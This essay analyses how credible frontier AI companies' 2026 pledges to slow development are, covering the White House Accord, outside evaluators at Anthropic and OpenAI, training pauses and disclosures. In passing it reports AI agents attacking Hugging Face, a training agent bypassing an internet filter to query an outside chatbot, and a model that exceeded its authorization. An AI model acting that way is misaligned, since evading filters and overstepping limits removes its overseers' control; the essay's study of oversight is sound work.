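On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic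 countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so the essay did not promise that Anthropic would slow down by itself. The company's promise was explicit, unconditional and unprompted, all of which made promises more informative in the experiments with people. It also has the right structure for a costly signal, because a developer that cuts corners has more to fear from an on-site evaluator than a careful one does. But the developer takes on that risk only when it lets the evaluators in, and can reduce it by limiting what they see.

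Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier", and he promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. His promise is weaker evidence than Amodei's because refusing would have looked bad, as it would for a game-show contestant asked by the host to promise. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A company can therefore publicly agree with Amodei while expecting to keep racing out of public view.

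### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorized hacking, have an internal team test these controls, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results.

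Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord describes what companies "should" do and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". In passages printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" and that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

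None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models, and signing the Accord reveals little about willingness to slow down. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both signed it, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* counts them among those who disagreed with Amodei's call.

A public promise like this arguably carries a penalty even if its text names none. The Federal Trade Commission can act against American companies that deceive consumers, and a company that advertises independent audits but never commissions them may be doing that. This makes the Accord more than cheap talk, at least for promises definite enough to be false, such as having a board committee for safety. The promise of "robust" controls doesn't qualify because robustness is a matter of opinion.

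But the threat is probably weak. The Commission would have to discover the breach and show that it misled consumers about something that mattered to them. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for violating a later order. If a company gained $1 billion by ignoring a promise and had a 1 in 10 chance of having to pay a penalty, the penalty would have to be at least $10 billion to deter it. The president who appoints the commissioners also presented the Accord as a way for companies to police themselves. And a company that fears prosecution for a false promise has more reason to make a vague one.

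### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had admitted six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

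METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute these in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Without this right, readers could not tell a complete report from a censored one, or ask why something was removed.

Only METR has these terms so far. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing what the company has written about chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

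Anthropic did not offer all this at once. CNA notes that Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The September promise therefore left much to negotiate, and a company could have kept it to the letter while offering much less generous terms.

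Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But bank supervisors can impose penalties, while METR can only publish. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also saw a difference in scale. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get large teams with decades of established procedure, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", although he still preferred having them to not having them.

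Whether METR's six-person team is large enough depends on what it is looking for. Suppose the team has time to read a fifth of the relevant records, chosen at random. It would miss a lapse that left a trace in only one record 80% of the time. It would miss a secret training run that left traces in ten separate records about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). The team may therefore be much better at checking a promise about large training runs than a promise about everyday safety practice. This assumes that Anthropic does not decide which records the team reads.

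The evaluators also depend on the company to some extent. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably choose someone else. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies. But METR does accept access to their models and uses them for free. If METR wrote a harsh report and Anthropic published it without retaliating, that would be better evidence of METR's independence than any contract.

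### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

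*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Apollo's terms in the most detail. Those terms differ from METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
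| **Conversations with staff** | Encouraged | With approved staff; otherwise Apollo must involve OpenAI first |
| **Publishing what staff tell them** | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Only if OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently |
| **Redactions** | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

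OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If it refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. A reader would not know how to interpret the refusal, because OpenAI might be hiding a problem or protecting a trade secret.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, compared these terms with what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Evaluators who cannot read Slack and can speak only with approved staff have much less access than an employee. She thinks interviews matter because staff can tell evaluators what they have missed.

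OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements. It calls this a first phase and says it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Mowshowitz thinks the four organizations are good choices and their investigations valuable, and he welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. But he says the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as part of what it owed under the Accord and did not mention the promise of 12 September, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company may be retreating to the weaker of its two pledges. He hopes the pilot will lead to the stronger one.

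His reading seems right for now. The Accord asks only for an independent evaluator, and four exceed that requirement, but the terms don't amount to "employee-like access" in the ordinary sense. Still, a company that wanted only to look open could have offered less. METR will set its own priorities within the training run and can run its own experiments, so it might find something that OpenAI would rather not know or publish. The agreements are therefore better evidence of openness than Altman's promise was, though they are also evidence that he promised too much.

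### Twice as fast as a year earlier

METR had already been studying Anthropic under separate terms. From 12 August to 29 October its staff examined internal data and interviewed researchers to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. They reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

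The figure comes mainly from an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other doubts, METR put the range at 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but considered this number very uncertain. Researchers told METR that they still used the models mostly as assistants. In informal polls, staff had estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR gave these estimates little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because individual productivity differs from the company's.

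The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may improve faster than elsewhere, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. Readers cannot judge these points well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

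The study does not support the claim that Anthropic broke its word by speeding up while Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Amodei published his essay less than seven weeks before the study ended, so nearly all of the progress that METR measured came before the pledge. He also said in the essay that AI was advancing drastically faster, which METR confirmed. Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators, not to improve its models at any particular rate.

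The study does show that Anthropic had not restrained itself much before September, and that a rival could have learned little from outside. Three unreleased models that the company had trained between July and October account for some of the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. A developer can delay its releases for months while using its unreleased models to help build the next ones.

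METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with internal data and concluded that the report understated the acceleration, so Anthropic's own publications were not a full substitute for METR's access. From reading the study and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought the company had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and McCandlish said it would soon publish its own analysis.

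METR could test a pledge to slow down by repeating the measurement in a year, on the same index and with unreleased models included. But a modest slowdown would be hard to detect, because if the rate fell from 1.9 to 1.6 times the old rate, the new estimate would still lie within the present confidence interval.

### Pauses, a shelved model and published data

OpenAI interrupted its training twice. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India (2026)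 reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

These acts surely cost OpenAI something, but a developer that meant to race might have done the same. Suppose that another attack would cost a company 100 in lawsuits and lost customers, and that a pause makes one 10 percentage points less likely. The pause is then worth 10 to any company, even one that cares only about itself. If pausing costs 6, an exploiter will do it too, but if it costs 15, only a company with some further reason will, such as concern for the public or a wish to earn its rivals' trust. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which figure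 is closer to what its pause actually cost.

The same doubt applies to shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A developer also loses less by cancelling a release if it can keep using the model in its own research. OpenAI's September pause would have restricted such use, at least for a time, so the two decisions together are better evidence of caution than either alone.

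Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to an accident. In November Amodei announced that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also put new frontier releases on hold until it becomes better at detecting misuse.

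Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October. With payoffs like those of the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt, a developer whose rival is racing does best to race too. Anthropic's policy since February would not have required it to wait while a rival raced, unless it had a significant lead. So either the company values restraint even when rivals do not join in, or it thinks it is further ahead than Amodei suggests, or the delay sets it back less than it appears to. It might have needed some of those weeks to secure the model anyway, and its researchers could keep improving existing models in the meantime.

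A six-week delay would also offset only part of the acceleration. If Anthropic made no progress for those six weeks and worked at 1.9 times its old rate for the rest of the year, it would still advance about 1.7 times as far in a year as it used to. Delaying pretraining stops only some of the work, so it slows progress less than this.

OpenAI did something different later in November, when it published figures on the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If it gives each successive word or piece of a word the probability *p*ᵢ, its perplexity over *n* of them is

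exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means a better model.

Companies have good reason to keep such figures private, since rivals could use them to judge how quickly the company is improving and whether their own methods are falling behind. Mowshowitz called the disclosure an excellent sign. It includes some of the kind of information that Anthropic removed from METR's study for fear of helping others. A developer that meant to race would have less reason to publish, unless the figures were flattering enough to attract investors and recruits or discourage competitors. If OpenAI kept updating the series, outsiders could also more easily notice a change of pace. The assessors could check the figures against the models.

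### Other reasons to slow down

California had just sued OpenAI when the company announced its assessors, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company in that position wants to be able to tell a court that independent experts are checking its work. OpenAI was already negotiating with reviewers in October, so the lawsuit cannot have been the original reason, but it could have made the company keener to finish the negotiations. Liability explains less of Amodei's position, because he wants AI companies to remain legally liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every safety rule.

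Better security also serves a developer's own interests. Anyone who stole a model's weights would get the product of an enormous investment, so an exploiter might well delay training until it could protect the weights.

Anthropic expected to go public in late November. A reputation for caution could reassure some investors, and warnings about self-improving AI also imply that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful. When Anthropic issued such a warning in June, sceptics suspected a business strategy. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, as saying that the big companies were all joining a "hype train". A developer that meant to race would be glad to issue such a warning, so it is poor evidence of restraint. A delay is better evidence because investors who hope for rapid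 growth have reason to dislike it.

The most common charge is that leading companies want rules that burden their competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules suited to developers with large legal teams would let those developers write the rules and then shut others out. Some bills try to prevent this by applying only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million a year, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether this spares them. Audits could favour large companies, since a $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million but 0.01% of the revenue of one that earned $50 billion.

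A limit on speed, by contrast, would most constrain whoever was developing frontier models fastest, so it would be a poor way to hurt startups. But it could still suit the leader, because if every developer had to advance at the same rate, each would keep its place. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that was behind might reasonably suspect a leader who proposed such a limit, but would have less reason to suspect one who slowed down alone.

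None of these motives makes a pledge false. Evaluators whom a developer admits to impress a court may still find things it would rather hide. But such a pledge may last only as long as the motive does. A rival can rely on it until the lawsuit ends or the shares are sold, and must then reassess what the developer would lose by breaking it.

### What binds the companies now

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five elements of a frontier AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarizes them, developers would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. The government could block models that failed independent tests. Evaluators would have employee-like access. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successors, and would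 have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

A law like this could change the incentives, because it would bind every American developer and punish breaches. No part of it is law yet. Anthropic describes its measures so far as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalize, so it can still reverse them, as it reversed its promise to pause.

One of these steps is a short version of the waiting period. Anthropic bars a new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work. The models that METR examined finished training a month or two apart. If a new one arrived every six weeks, a 14-day wait would take up a third of the time in which each was the best available. The legal version, a wait of 60 to 90 days, would last longer than the gap between models, so each model would have at least one successor before it could help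 with that research. It would therefore slow research far more than Anthropic's own rule.

Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That promise is easy to make, since only the company can tell what it believes. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. His answer would distinguish someone who races only because he fears what others will do from someone who would go ahead anyway.

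Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that its first two elements would constrain the companies. He does not see how to specify a risk report so that an unwilling company couldn't game it, and he points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually follows. He also thinks that the promise of employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company, because both have intellectual property to protect. Others want much more than a limit on the pace of development. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to the essay by renewing his call, with Senator Bernie Sanders, for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

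Outsiders can check some of the present commitments themselves, but need the evaluators for others.

| Commitment | What would show whether the company kept it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Schedules written before November, compared with the day pretraining starts |
| Anthropic keeps new models out of research for 14 days | Logs of when each model finished training and when researchers first used it |
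| Anthropic holds back frontier releases until it detects misuse better | Its releases, and test results from before and after the improvement |
| OpenAI gives evaluators employee-like access | Whether the next phase includes internal messages and conversations that OpenAI has not approved |
| Signatories of the Accord bring in outside evaluators | Whether all six name their evaluators and let them publish |

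METR's six staff are well placed to check the first two, if Anthropic lets them see the schedules and logs and publish what they find. The most revealing moment may come in January, when Anthropic will start pretraining if the safeguards are ready. If they are, nobody will learn much about what it would have done otherwise. If METR reports that they are not ready and Anthropic waits while Google keeps releasing models, Anthropic will have done something very unlikely for a developer that meant to race.
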